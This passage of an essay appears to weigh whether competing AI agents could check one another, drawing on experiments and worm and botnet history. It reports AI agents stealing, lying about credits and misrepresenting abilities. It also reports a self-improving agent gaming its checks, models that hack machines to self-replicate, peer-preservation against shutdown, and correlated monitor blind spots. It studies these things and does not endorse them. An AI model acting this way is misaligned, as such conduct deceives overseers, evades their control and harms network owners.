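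When both sides extrapolated, they usually survived together and both populations exploded, which happened under none of the other rules. In the runs where both survived, predators increased on average from 50 to about 49,500 and prey from 100 to about 7,450. This follows largely from the rules, under which growth in either population made the other breed faster and no shortage of food ever stopped them. Fioretti and Policarpi compare the result to economic growth under capitalism.

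A real population would run into some limit, but the simulation shows how two rivals can persist without keeping each other's numbers down. The same might happen if attackers and defenders each bought more computers whenever the other did.

### A market for arithmetic

In Tierra, programs could both multiply and take resources from one another. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, October 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents multiplied but never met. Each market had 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task.

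In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same problem, multiplying two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtracting one product from the other. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, it paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the token market, there was no fine, but the agent paid one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) it wrote.

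An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt, and the experimenters removed it. To replace it, they picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". The agents had no memory, and nobody told them the payment rules, their results or that they could go bankrupt, so they could not have planned any of what followed.

As a control, Pilgrim and colleagues ran a neutral condition without money. Each round, they removed two agents at random and replaced them with altered copies of other randomly chosen agents. They ran each condition ten times.

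| | Accuracy market | Token market | Neutral control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first to last round | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Founders with living descendants at the end | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Largest family's share of the final population | 47% | 93% | 32% |

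At the start, the pressure on the agents was about the same in both markets. An agent that was right 37% of the time lost an average of 215 units a round in the accuracy market, and one that wrote 309 tokens lost 209 in the token market. Either would go bankrupt in about five rounds. To break even, an agent had to be right 80% of the time in the first market or write no more than 100 tokens in the second.

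In the token market, prompts that discouraged writing therefore spread. By the end, they contained phrases such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". The model needs to write out its working to multiply large numbers reliably, so accuracy fell too, even though the experimenters had put a price only on tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and the number of tokens had a correlation of 0.82.

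Rewriting alone may have changed the agents, since accuracy in the neutral control rose from 38% to 67% without any selection. With only ten runs, this rise could be chance (p = 0.12), but the model may also tend to add careful instructions whenever it rewrites a prompt. That tendency may explain some of the improvement in the accuracy market, although final accuracy there was still significantly higher than in the control. In the token market, selection would have had to overcome the same tendency, which makes the fall to 10% more convincing evidence of selection.

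The token market also lost its variety quickly. In eight of its ten runs, every agent in the last round descended from a single founder. This never happened in the control, even though both conditions replaced about two agents a round. The agents were competing for 20 places, and each place one family occupied was unavailable to all the others, as if every competition coefficient were 1. The rules did not favor rare families, so a small advantage was enough to eliminate most of the rest.

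Pilgrim and colleagues chose this design to isolate selection, and it does that well. It cannot show whether agents would check one another, because no agent could affect another except by surviving. The design is also closer to breeding than to an ecosystem, since people wrote the payment rules and the program did the copying. Boudry expects breeders to keep AIs obedient and helpful, but the breeders in the token market ended up with nearly useless agents because the payment rule rewarded something other than usefulness. Pilgrim and colleagues acknowledge that buyers who checked the answers would soon notice an accuracy of 10%, but in many markets buyers cannot or do not check.

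Other experiments that Pilgrim and colleagues summarize did let agents interact. In one from 2026, agents bid against each other for contracts, then rewrote their own instructions. They began misrepresenting their abilities, which won them more contracts. In another, a language model wrote strategic advice for two competing sellers, who used it to coordinate their prices. In a third, agents played a game of giving over ten generations. Cooperation increased among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those running on GPT-4o, so a result from one model may not hold for another.

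### Five towns

Emergence AI, a company that develops AI agents, created simulated towns in which agents could help, rob and attack one another. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five towns of ten agents each, all with the same roles, rules and starting conditions. In each of four towns, all the agents ran on a single model, while the fifth town had agents running on different models.

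Agents lost energy constantly and died if it reached zero. Recharging cost credits, which they could earn, beg for or steal. They could also write laws, expel members or create new ones if 70% voted for it. The following figures come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's own report. Crimes are successful assaults, thefts and acts of arson over 15 days.

| Town | Survivors | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
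| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about four days | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within seven days | 2 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 |

Emergence AI ran each kind of town "several times" but doesn't say how many. It says the general pattern was the same each time and the published figures come from one representative run per town. Without the other runs, readers can't tell how much of the difference between three survivors and, say, five is luck.

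In the single-model towns, peace did not always go with survival. All the agents in the Gemini town survived while committing hundreds of crimes, and the agents in the GPT-5-mini town died out with almost no conflict because they neglected to recharge. The Claude town was peaceful but not entirely honest. Akkil and colleagues checked messages against payment records and confirmed 18 cases there, more than in any other town, in which an agent begged for credits and claimed to have none while it still held some.

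### Did the mixture help?

Emergence AI suggests, based on the mixed town's intermediate results, that variety may partly prevent runaway escalation. The news site heise took the opposite view in *Research simulation*, writing that the mixture combined "the worst of all worlds".

We would expect an intermediate result even if the agents had no influence on one another. The mixed town had two agents running on Claude, two on GPT-5-mini, three on Grok and three on Gemini. If each had fared as the average agent did in its own model's town, the two Claude agents and the three Gemini agents would have survived, and the ten agents would have committed about 260 crimes. Only three survived, so there is no sign that mixing models helped the agents survive. The company's report gives 352 crimes, but the breakdown by agent in Akkil and colleagues' paper adds up to 237. Depending on which figure is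 right, the mixed town had somewhat more crime than this rough calculation predicts or slightly less.

Crime in the mixed town rose steeply and then, according to Emergence AI, leveled off when seven of the agents died. Akkil and colleagues mention the possibility that the population had developed some restraint of its own, but with only three agents left, there were few potential criminals or victims.

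The best evidence for a restraining effect is the behavior of the Grok agents. In the all-Grok town, 4.6% of their actions broke the rules, compared with 0.4% in the mixed town. Fighting in the all-Grok town began within hours. One agent punched another, who punched back at once, and within 90 minutes a third had joined in with threats and theft. Agents that are quick to retaliate may be much less dangerous among neighbors that are not, but this evidence comes from three agents in one published run, so the effect may not hold up.

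The mixed town also contains a small example of one agent trying to check another. Flora, a Gemini agent, burned down buildings throughout the run and twice burned the home of Kade, a Claude agent. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora and then robbed it twice. These were Kade's only offenses in 4,122 actions, and Akkil and colleagues cite them as a sign that a peaceful model can pick up bad habits from its neighbors. They could equally be described as the kind of punishment that advocates of rivalry hope for. They did not stop Flora, which set 12 fires on the twelfth day.

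Voting offered a stronger check. Flora and another Gemini agent, Mira, committed 91% of the offenses in the breakdown by agent, and the town eventually voted to remove Mira, who cast the deciding vote. The designers had built voting into the town, with a software administrator to carry out the decisions, so this check is closer to Brin's referees than to predators and prey.

Mixing models also changed which model played which role, and some roles encouraged conflict. For instance, the instructions for the "conflict mediator" recommended physical confrontations. Neither the role nor the model alone can explain the crimes. Agents with the same instructions committed none in the Claude town, and the mediator in the mixed town committed only three offenses, while Flora and Mira, which also ran on Gemini, committed 216.

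The main limitation for ecology is that no town ever gained an agent. The mixed town approved the creation of one new member, but it never appeared. Because agents could die but none were added, the towns cannot show whether a successful type would take over or a rare one recover. They do show that agents can behave differently among other kinds of agents than among their own, so testing a model alone may not reveal how it would treat its rivals.

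### Competing for a scarce resource

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), Neil Johnson, the physicist who criticized Haldane and May's bank models, ran an experiment on AI agents that compete for a limited resource, such as charging points for electric cars. Seven agents repeatedly decide whether to try to use a resource that has room for between one and six of them. If there is room for everyone who tries, those who tried gain a point and those who held back lose one. If too many try, the resource is overloaded, so those who tried lose a point and those who held back gain one.

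Each agent in the more sophisticated versions runs on a small language model that forecasts how many agents will try next, based on the numbers from recent rounds. Some agents try when the forecast suggests there will be room, while others tend to do the opposite. In some versions agents can adjust this tendency as they learn, and in the most elaborate one they also form groups with similar agents.

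Johnson compared these agents with a much simpler population in which each agent flips a weighted coin to decide whether to try for a place. With seven agents and two places, each tries with a probability of two-sevenths, and more than two would try in 32% of rounds. With a single place, the coin-flipping agents would overload the resource in 26% of rounds, while the agents that learned and formed groups overloaded it in 91.5%. With five places, the coin-flipping agents would overload it in 36% of rounds, while the learning agents almost never did. The learning agents began to do better than the coin-flipping ones when there was room for about half the agents.

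The reason is largely the size of the groups relative to the number of places. The agents usually sorted themselves into two opposing groups of three and one loner, and members of a group tended to act together. Three agents are too many for two places but fit easily into five. When the resource was scarce, identical models that learned did worst, because all seven might try at once. Opposing groups did better than this, so diversity helped, but independent coin flips did better still.

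Johnson also found that some agents did very well while the system failed. When the resource had only one place, agents that followed the forecast in the most elaborate version won in 84% of rounds. But the resource was overloaded in nearly all rounds, and agents could then win only by staying away, so most of these wins went to agents that did not use the resource.

The coins also had an advantage over the other agents, because they were weighted using the true number of places and agents. Johnson concludes that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should give all the cars the same cheap software. That would work if the software made independent random choices with the right odds. But if every car ran an identical model that read the same data and chose in the same way, the cars might well all arrive together.

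The language models in this experiment had only 124 million to 410 million weights because Johnson wanted models that could run on a phone or in a car without an internet connection. He reports that Mori and others put GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 into the same game, and that the larger, more capable models did worse. So the problem does not seem to be only that small models are less capable.

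Johnson's agents compete, since each one that tries to use the resource leaves less room for the rest. But they can obstruct one another only by crowding, and none can single out a rival that takes too much. If one agent tried in every round, the others could avoid an overload only by holding back more often, which would leave the resource to that agent.

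## Measurements of copying, self-improvement and shared weights

The agents in Johnson's experiment and Emergence AI's towns did not multiply. Outside such experiments, an AI population can grow as fast as someone finds computers to run it. Its abilities can change within months, whether developers or the AI itself makes the improvements. And the agents people rely on to restrain one another may all run on the same weights. Foxes and rabbits differ from AI agents in all these ways, and any of these differences could undo a competitive check.

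### Tests of self-replication

Until 2026, researchers mostly tested the parts of self-replication separately. RepliBench, which Black and others published in 2025, divided it into obtaining resources, obtaining model weights, installing them on other computers and staying there. On 15 of the 20 families of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. An agent that succeeds on only 7% of tries would meet that threshold. To replicate, an agent must also get through every stage in a single run.

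Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. An agent starting on one machine had to break into a second, deliberately vulnerable machine and install a working copy of a model there. A run counted as a success only if the copy answered requests.

| Model | Released | Success, leaving out refusals | Success in all runs |
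|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open weights) | | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open weights) | | 33% | 27% |

The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. Their scores therefore measure how well they could start a population of a different, weaker model. Only the Qwen models reproduced in the biological sense. Copies of Qwen3.5-122B then attacked further machines, with success rates of 9% on the second and 6% on the third. The decline doesn't show that copies are worse than their parents, because the machines had different weaknesses. Air and colleagues report that the copies mostly kept their abilities.

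In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India, with no human help after the first instruction. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes in total. This single successful chain shows that such spread is possible, but not how often it would succeed.

Each replication took between 30 and 60 minutes. If every copy makes one attempt an hour, succeeds with probability q, and never gets shut down, the population multiplies by 1 + q every hour on average.

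| Success rate | Doubling time | Copies after one day, starting from one |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 12 hours | 4 |
| 19% | 4 hours | 65 |
| 33% | 2.4 hours | 940 |
| 81% | 1.2 hours | 1.5 million |

Some microbes multiply at these speeds. Gause's *Paramecium aurelia* doubled in about 15 hours, and gut bacteria can double in 20 minutes on rich food. No animal with abilities comparable to an AI agent's multiplies nearly as fast. The Nile perch population in Lake Victoria took about 11 months to double.

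The table also assumes an endless supply of machines as weak as the test ones, which doesn't exist. The test machines had no layers of defense, and the agents knew where to find them. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to replication in the wild would be finding machines that an agent could reach and break into and that had the right chips. Few servers on the internet have such chips today.

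Slow detection matters more than the exact success rate. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 report that put the median time for a company to detect an intruder at ten days. In that time, a population growing at even 6% an hour would pass a million copies if nothing else limited it.

The ability to replicate also doesn't imply a tendency to do it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported in 2025 that its measure of the ability had risen from 5% to 60% in two years, but that it had seen no spontaneous attempts. Zhang and others did find that over half of the models they tested tried to replicate under operational pressure, but those models already controlled a cluster of computers. For now, a self-replicating population seems more likely to begin with a person starting it on purpose than with a model acting spontaneously.

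### The price of a birth and the price of a life

A copied agent has all its parent's skills as soon as it starts, whereas a vixen must feed her cubs for months before they can hunt. This is because the developer paid for the training once and the result is a file. Installing and running a copy of Qwen3.6-27B takes a single chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. Qwen3.5-122B needs two better chips, which rent for $5 to $8 an hour for the pair.

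Keeping the copy running costs far more. At $1 to $2 an hour, one copy of the smaller model costs roughly $9,000 to $17,500 a year, and a thousand cost $9 million or more. The carrying capacity for AI agents therefore depends mainly on who pays for upkeep. Honest agents have to earn the money from customers, while those running on stolen computers have to keep finding machines whose owners don't notice.

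Fast copying also does little to protect a small population from chance accidents, but it makes a large cleanup less effective. If investigators delete 999 of every 1,000 copies, a population that doubles every 2.4 hours can replace them in about a day, provided it still has machines to move to.

Investigators can copy themselves too, and they don't have to break into anything first. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) mentions that OpenAI's roughly 10,000 mathematical agents had a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in about 88 hours. A company that can do this could put as many agents on an investigation. Fast copying therefore favors whichever side has more chips and acts first, attacker or investigator, and this makes a late response much more damaging than it is among animals.

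### Improvement from outside and from within

A rabbit population gets faster only as slow rabbits leave fewer young. AI systems can improve because a developer trains a better model or because the system changes itself. Developers compete under laws, budgets and public scrutiny, and their methods tend to leak or be reinvented by rivals. But a system that improved its own ability to improve might get far ahead of its rivals.

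The line between the two is not sharp. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of self-improvement. A coding agent that finds a way around a permission check and then forgets it has made only a local change. If it saves the trick as a skill, it has adapted persistently, and models that train on its work may pick up the trick too. Recursive development means changing the procedures that generate, judge or accept later updates. Many current systems adapt persistently without changing those procedures, and a higher test score doesn't show which kind of change produced it.

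Lo and Zhao asked how much faster a population can adapt when its members direct the search for improvements. In their model, the world is in one of two states in each generation. With probability p it is in the first state, where only individuals that chose action a have offspring, and otherwise only those that chose action b do. If a fraction f of a lineage chooses a, and each successful individual has m offspring, the lineage's expected logarithmic growth is

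log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

Long-run growth is highest when f equals p. A lineage that always bets on the likelier state does well until the other state occurs, then dies out. For small errors, the growth lost is about (f − p)²/[2p(1 − p)], so halving the gap between f and p cuts the loss to a quarter.

Now p changes from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already behaves as the new conditions require, and the rest still have f at 0.4. In Darwinian evolution, individuals don't change, and the population adapts only as descendants of those that already fit outnumber the others. In Lamarckian evolution, named after a naturalist who thought that parents pass on traits they acquire, the others also learn. They close a tenth of the gap in each generation, and their offspring start from there. In agent-directed evolution, the others first try variants of themselves, each of which closes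 a random share of the gap, up to half. They keep the best variant, then learn as before.

| Loss still remaining | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, 1 variant | Agent-directed, 10 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 generations | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

In the Lamarckian case, the gap after 22 generations is 0.9²², or about a tenth, of its original size, so the loss is about a hundredth. Lo and Zhao chose the learning rate and the other inputs for illustration and did not measure them in any AI system. With these inputs, their proof of the ranking also requires learning to close more than 7.8% of the gap per generation.

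Still, the comparison shows how much the ecological equations may leave out by holding attack rates constant. If prey could adapt within six generations while their predators needed 145, the predators would in effect face a new kind of prey before they had begun to respond to the old one. If both sides directed their own adaptation, neither would have that advantage, but attack rates would still vary.

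The model also gives a reason to doubt that a lead in computing power would grow without limit. If a variant can close at most half the gap, an agent that tried an unlimited number of variants would still adapt less than twice as fast as an agent that tried one. Even if a single variant could close the whole gap, an agent that tried a hundred variants would adapt only about 1.7 times as fast as one that tried ten. A rival with a tenth of the chips would therefore fall behind by less than a factor of ten.

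That result assumes that the agent chooses how many variants to try but never changes its ability to learn from them. Believers in runaway self-improvement would reject this assumption. An AI that raised its own learning rate would be doing recursive development in Gong and colleagues' sense, and Lo and Zhao's ceiling would rise with that rate.

Their other main result is that an agent can improve quickly in the wrong direction. Suppose the test that guides its search favors 0.65 when the right value is 0.6. The agent reaches 0.65 just as quickly as it would have reached 0.6, and more variants only get it there sooner. Natural selection still favors lineages at 0.6, because they actually have more offspring, but their advantage is only about 0.5% per generation. If they start as one in 10,000, they need about 1,700 generations to become half the population.

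Something like this has happened in the Darwin Gödel Machine, the program that rewrites its own coding agents. Lo and Zhao report that one descendant earned a perfect score by removing the markers researchers used to detect false reports of tool use. Competition could help, since rivals and customers test an AI against something other than its own scoring rule, but it would be a weak check if it took 1,700 generations to correct a system that changes direction in six.

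### How long a lead lasts

The clearest recent jump in capability came from a developer's new model. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on the hardest simulated company network the institute has built. The designers did not plant a route into it. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12.

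AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A perfect score in 12 runs is also compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%. These limitations make the result a poor guide to how the models would do against a defended company, though they don't account for the difference between the old model and the new ones.

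Tests that require many correct steps in a row also make progress look more sudden than it is. If an attack needs 30 steps, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes 4% of its attempts, while one that gets each right 99.5% of the time finishes 86%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a large but less dramatic change on other tests. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge at the top level.

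The best measurements of how soon rivals could match such a jump compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with open models, whose weights anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a closed model first reached each open model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier open models, going back to Llama 3.1 in 2024, were two to six months behind when they came out.

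Other estimates are similar or somewhat longer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months in general ability since January 2026. For computer attack and defense, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months as of October. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated it at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

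The measured lag depends on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for public benchmarks, deliberately or not, so the longer figure may be closer to the truth. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, in which case a lag measured from the public release would be too short.

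No developer has stayed more than a year ahead of the open models on any of these measures. That is evidence against a permanent lead, but it is less reassuring about a decisive one, because a lead could become decisive well within a few months. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run on AISI's network took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. At that speed, one agent working without a break could complete more than 800 runs during a six-month lag.

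A constant lag in months also means a growing difference in ability if progress speeds up. Air and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a rival four months behind can complete tasks half as long as the leader's, and a rival seven months behind can complete tasks less than a third as long. If the doubling time fell to two months, a rival four months behind could complete tasks only a quarter as long. Task length isn't carrying capacity, so these ratios can't be used directly in the competition equations, where coefficients of 0.5 allow coexistence only up to a carrying capacity ratio of two.

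The lag helps defend against criminals. AISI describes it as time to prepare, when defenders can use the strongest closed models before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Once weights are public, nobody can withdraw them. LeCun's good AIs would start with a lead of some months over bad ones built on open models, but they might not use it in time. In October, Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM 5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes.

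Followers can partly make up for weaker models by running more copies. AISI calculated that a long run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so the price of one Opus run would buy 71 DeepSeek runs. But DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far on AISI's simulated network as an older, mid-range Claude model, and running more copies helps little if they all get stuck at the same step.

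### Rivals with the same blind spots

If copies tend to fail together, adding more of them does little to strengthen the check. Using different models helps, but less than one would hope. Kim and others compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had four choices, so two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

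Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or with the same basic design, and also between more accurate models, even those made by different companies. Some of this agreement may be harmless, because on many questions one wrong answer is nearly right, and good models would tend to choose it. Goel and others (2025) used a different measure that also accounts for the models' confidence, and likewise found that errors became more alike as models became more capable. They also found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, which is a drawback in an AI meant to find a rival's faults.

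Even a moderate correlation removes most of the benefit of a second monitor. If two monitors each miss a fraction m of cases, and φ is the correlation between their misses, then both miss a case with probability

m² + φm(1 − m)

If m is 1% and the monitors' misses are uncorrelated, both miss one case in 10,000. They both miss about one in 330 if φ is 0.3, and one in 100 if φ is 1. When φ is 0.3, the second monitor is still worth having because it catches about two-thirds of what the first misses. But a designer who assumed independence would underestimate the number of cases both monitors miss by a factor of about 30. The 60% figure is not a direct estimate of φ, because it counts identical wrong answers on tests rather than missed offenses.

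Related models can also pass on unintended traits. Cloud and others (2025) instructed a model to love a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model on those numbers alone. The second model often developed the same fondness, an effect they called subliminal learning. The effect generally appeared only when the two models had the same base, meaning that they started from the same weights before any special training.

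A short calculation suggests why a student picks up a teacher's traits when both start from the same base model. Suppose the student is still at the base, and further training has shifted the teacher's weights from it by a small amount Δ. Let J be the matrix that gives the effect of each weight on the model's outputs. On any material, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. A training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's shifts the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The component of that shift along Δ is proportional to ‖JΔ‖², which cannot be negative, so the student moves toward the teacher even if the material is only numbers. The calculation gives no reason to expect a student with a different base to acquire the teacher's traits.

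According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers have found the effect in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and small open models from the Qwen and Gemma families. The paper attributes it to LoRA, a cheap training method that adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, a developer who retrained every weight might not see the effect. The explanation is hard to check for the GPT models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works.

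A company might train a cheap monitor on the outputs of the model it is supposed to watch, and both might then share a fault that no one could find in the training material. Investigators would have trouble proving afterward that the monitor got the fault from the model. Gong and colleagues warn that similar failures in several descendants do not prove that one passed the failure to another, since they may all have learned it from a common source.

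A monitor might also see a fault and fail to act on it. In 2026 Yujin Potter and others described peer-preservation, in which a model acts without being asked to keep another model from being shut down. They observed this in scenarios built for the purpose, so their results don't show how often deployed agents would do the same. But Brin's scheme needs AIs that gain by exposing one another, and an inclination to protect other models would undermine it. If the inclination extended to competitors' models, buying the monitor from a different company would not remove it.

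### The corn blight of 1970

Farmers have long experience with populations of near-identical organisms. In 1970 southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, destroyed about 15% of the US corn crop. Seed companies had found a Texas strain of corn that produced no pollen, which spared them the expense of removing tassels by hand to make hybrid seed. The trait came from the cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus, and by 1970 about 85% of US corn had that cytoplasm.

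The hybrids had different genes in the nucleus and differed in height, yield and ripening time, but they all had the Texas cytoplasm. When a new race of the fungus appeared with a toxin that attacked cells containing this cytoplasm, planting several hybrids gave farmers no protection, even though it might reasonably have seemed to spread the risk.

AI agents that run on the same weights may resemble those hybrids, even if their names, instructions and tools differ. An input that deceives one of them may deceive the rest. Recovery could be quicker, though. Seed companies had to grow new seed, and the harvest recovered the following year, while a developer that finds a flaw in a closed model can replace every copy within hours. With an open model, each user would have to replace their own copy, and some would not want to.

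Uniformity would be just as much of a weakness in a harmful population. If every rogue agent ran on the same weights, investigators could use one reliable way of recognizing or stopping them against them all, much as the fungus exploited a weakness the corn plants shared. The copies in Air and colleagues' study were a little less uniform because the agents configured each new one differently. Air and colleagues list this variation among the reasons detection would be difficult.

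### How differently copies can behave

Copies of one model do not always act alike. Qwen3.5-122B, with the same weights throughout, refused to take part in 62% of Air and colleagues' runs against the first machine, none against the second and 78% against the third. Different standing instructions were enough to make Pilgrim and colleagues' agents accurate in one market and nearly useless in the other. Johnson's identical models split into opposing groups. Further training can change copies even more, for instance by removing their tendency to refuse harmful requests.

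This is good evidence that two copies of a model can take opposite sides. A company could instruct one copy to do a job and another to look for faults in the work, and reward each accordingly. The evidence is weaker that the second copy would find faults that the first one missed. Instructions can make a model more careful or more suspicious, but they can't supply knowledge that its training left out.

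Giving both copies the same cases and counting the ones that both miss would show how much different instructions help the second copy catch the first copy's mistakes. If each copy misses 5% of cases and their errors are independent, both will miss 0.25%. A measured rate of 0.3% would mean that different instructions had made the second copy almost as useful as an unrelated model. At 4%, the second copy would have caught only one in five of the first copy's mistakes.

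## Records of software and AI agents in real networks

Programs that copy themselves have been spreading through computer networks since the 1980s. A worm breaks into one machine after another without help from users. A botnet is a set of infected machines that one operator controls remotely, often to flood a website with so much traffic that it fails. Worms and botnets provide the longest record of how self-copying software behaves outside the laboratory.

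Boudry calls this record a "decades-long natural experiment" and finds it reassuring. Worms and viruses have had billions of machines to attack, yet they have not taken over the internet, and an industry now hunts them. He accepts that a new virus may have the advantage for a while, but expects defenders to catch up long before it infects every computer. He allows one exception, an AI that improves itself too fast for anyone to respond, but considers it very implausible.

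He is right that there has been no takeover, but defenders may be only part of the reason, and programs that attack other programs may have done little to prevent one.

### A worm that hunted another worm

The Blaster worm appeared on August 11, 2003, and spread through a flaw in Windows. Bailey, Cooke and colleagues (2005) estimated in *The Blaster Worm* that it infected 100,000 or more systems and caused millions of dollars in damage. About a week later, somebody released a second worm, called Welchia or Nachi, that entered through the same flaw. Bekker (2003) explained in *'White Hat' Worm Tries to Remove Blaster* that the second worm removed any copy of Blaster it found and tried to install Microsoft's repair for the flaw. Welchia is about as close as ordinary software has come to Stephenson's idea of building AIs to prey on other AIs.

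CBS News' *New Worms On Cyber-Prowl* reported that Welchia itself disrupted Air Canada's reservation systems, so travelers in Vancouver had to check in by hand, and interfered with computers that Kentucky used for Medicaid and food stamps. In a message to a security mailing list, Weaver (2003) cited a report that three-quarters of the US Navy and Marine Corps intranet had become unusable, and thought this should be the end of "defensive worms". According to IT World Canada, the Navy confirmed the infection but denied that the network had gone offline. Both accounts could be accurate, since a network can stay connected but be too congested to use.

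Unlike foxes that eat only rabbits, Welchia didn't need its prey to multiply. It could infect any Windows machine with the flaw Blaster used, whether or not Blaster was there, and it could also enter through a second flaw that Blaster didn't use. Welchia became a pest itself, as the rosy wolfsnail did in Hawaii. According to lecture slides from ICIR (2005), an internet research center in Berkeley, most of the infections people attributed to Blaster were really Welchia.

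In *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath*, Van Dussen (2004), who had tracked the Welchia worm since August 2003, estimated that people had cleaned only 20% to 30% of the infected machines. The remaining copies deleted themselves when their machines restarted after January 1, 2004, and network traffic returned to normal. This is one person's estimate, but it suggests that the worm's built-in time limit removed more copies than people did. About a month later, a new version was circulating. DShield's *Nachia B Worm, Microsoft XML* reported that it could enter through two more flaws and also removed files left by another worm, MyDoom.

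Blaster outlived Welchia, the worm that hunted it. Bailey and colleagues found Blaster still active in 2005, despite cleanup efforts and a removal tool from Microsoft. eWeek's *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming* reported that 79% of the tool's Blaster removals were from the original Windows XP and the other 21% from its first update. Almost none were from the second update, which Microsoft had redesigned so that Blaster could not enter by its main route. Removing the worm's habitat in this way worked better than hunting the worm.

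Defenders also became faster at recovering. In eWeek's *Sasser*, a Microsoft manager said recovery had taken 38 days after Blaster but five after Sasser, the next big worm. These figures support Boudry's view that defenders adapt, though they are Microsoft's own and the two worms were different.

One worm can reduce another by prompting people to act. According to the ICIR slides, Blaster's arrival cleared up 80% of an older worm, Code Red 2. If that happened because administrators responded to Blaster by cleaning and repairing their machines, it was apparent competition, like that between Guam's lizards and birds, with the administrators in the role of the snakes.

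### Botnets that compete for devices

Rivalry is more direct among botnets. Mirai, which appeared in 2016, broke into routers, cameras and other household devices by trying common passwords. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* puts its peak at 600,000 infections. One of its creators published the code that October, and dozens of variants followed. Trend Micro's *Worm War* describes how criminals use such published code to take devices from rival groups.

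In *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things*, Griffioen and Doerr set up 7,500 decoy devices and used 300 million attempted break-ins to study how variants of the Mirai malware compete. The variants targeted many of the same devices, and their developers copied one another's methods. Those that withstood their rivals differed in some way, such as exploiting a new flaw, targeting a particular region, or blocking the route they had used to get in so that rivals couldn't use it.

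The most surprising finding was that these botnets could not sustain themselves. Restarting a device was enough to remove the original Mirai. Suppose each infected device infects an average of 0.8 others before its owner restarts it. One device that the operators infect themselves then leads to 0.8 more infections, those lead to 0.64, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.8), or five, including the first. The botnet lasts only as long as its operators keep infecting new devices directly, much as the populations in Gause's dishes depended on new arrivals. So Mirai's descendants did not take over the internet partly because they were poor at reproducing, which has little to do with how well defenders adapted.

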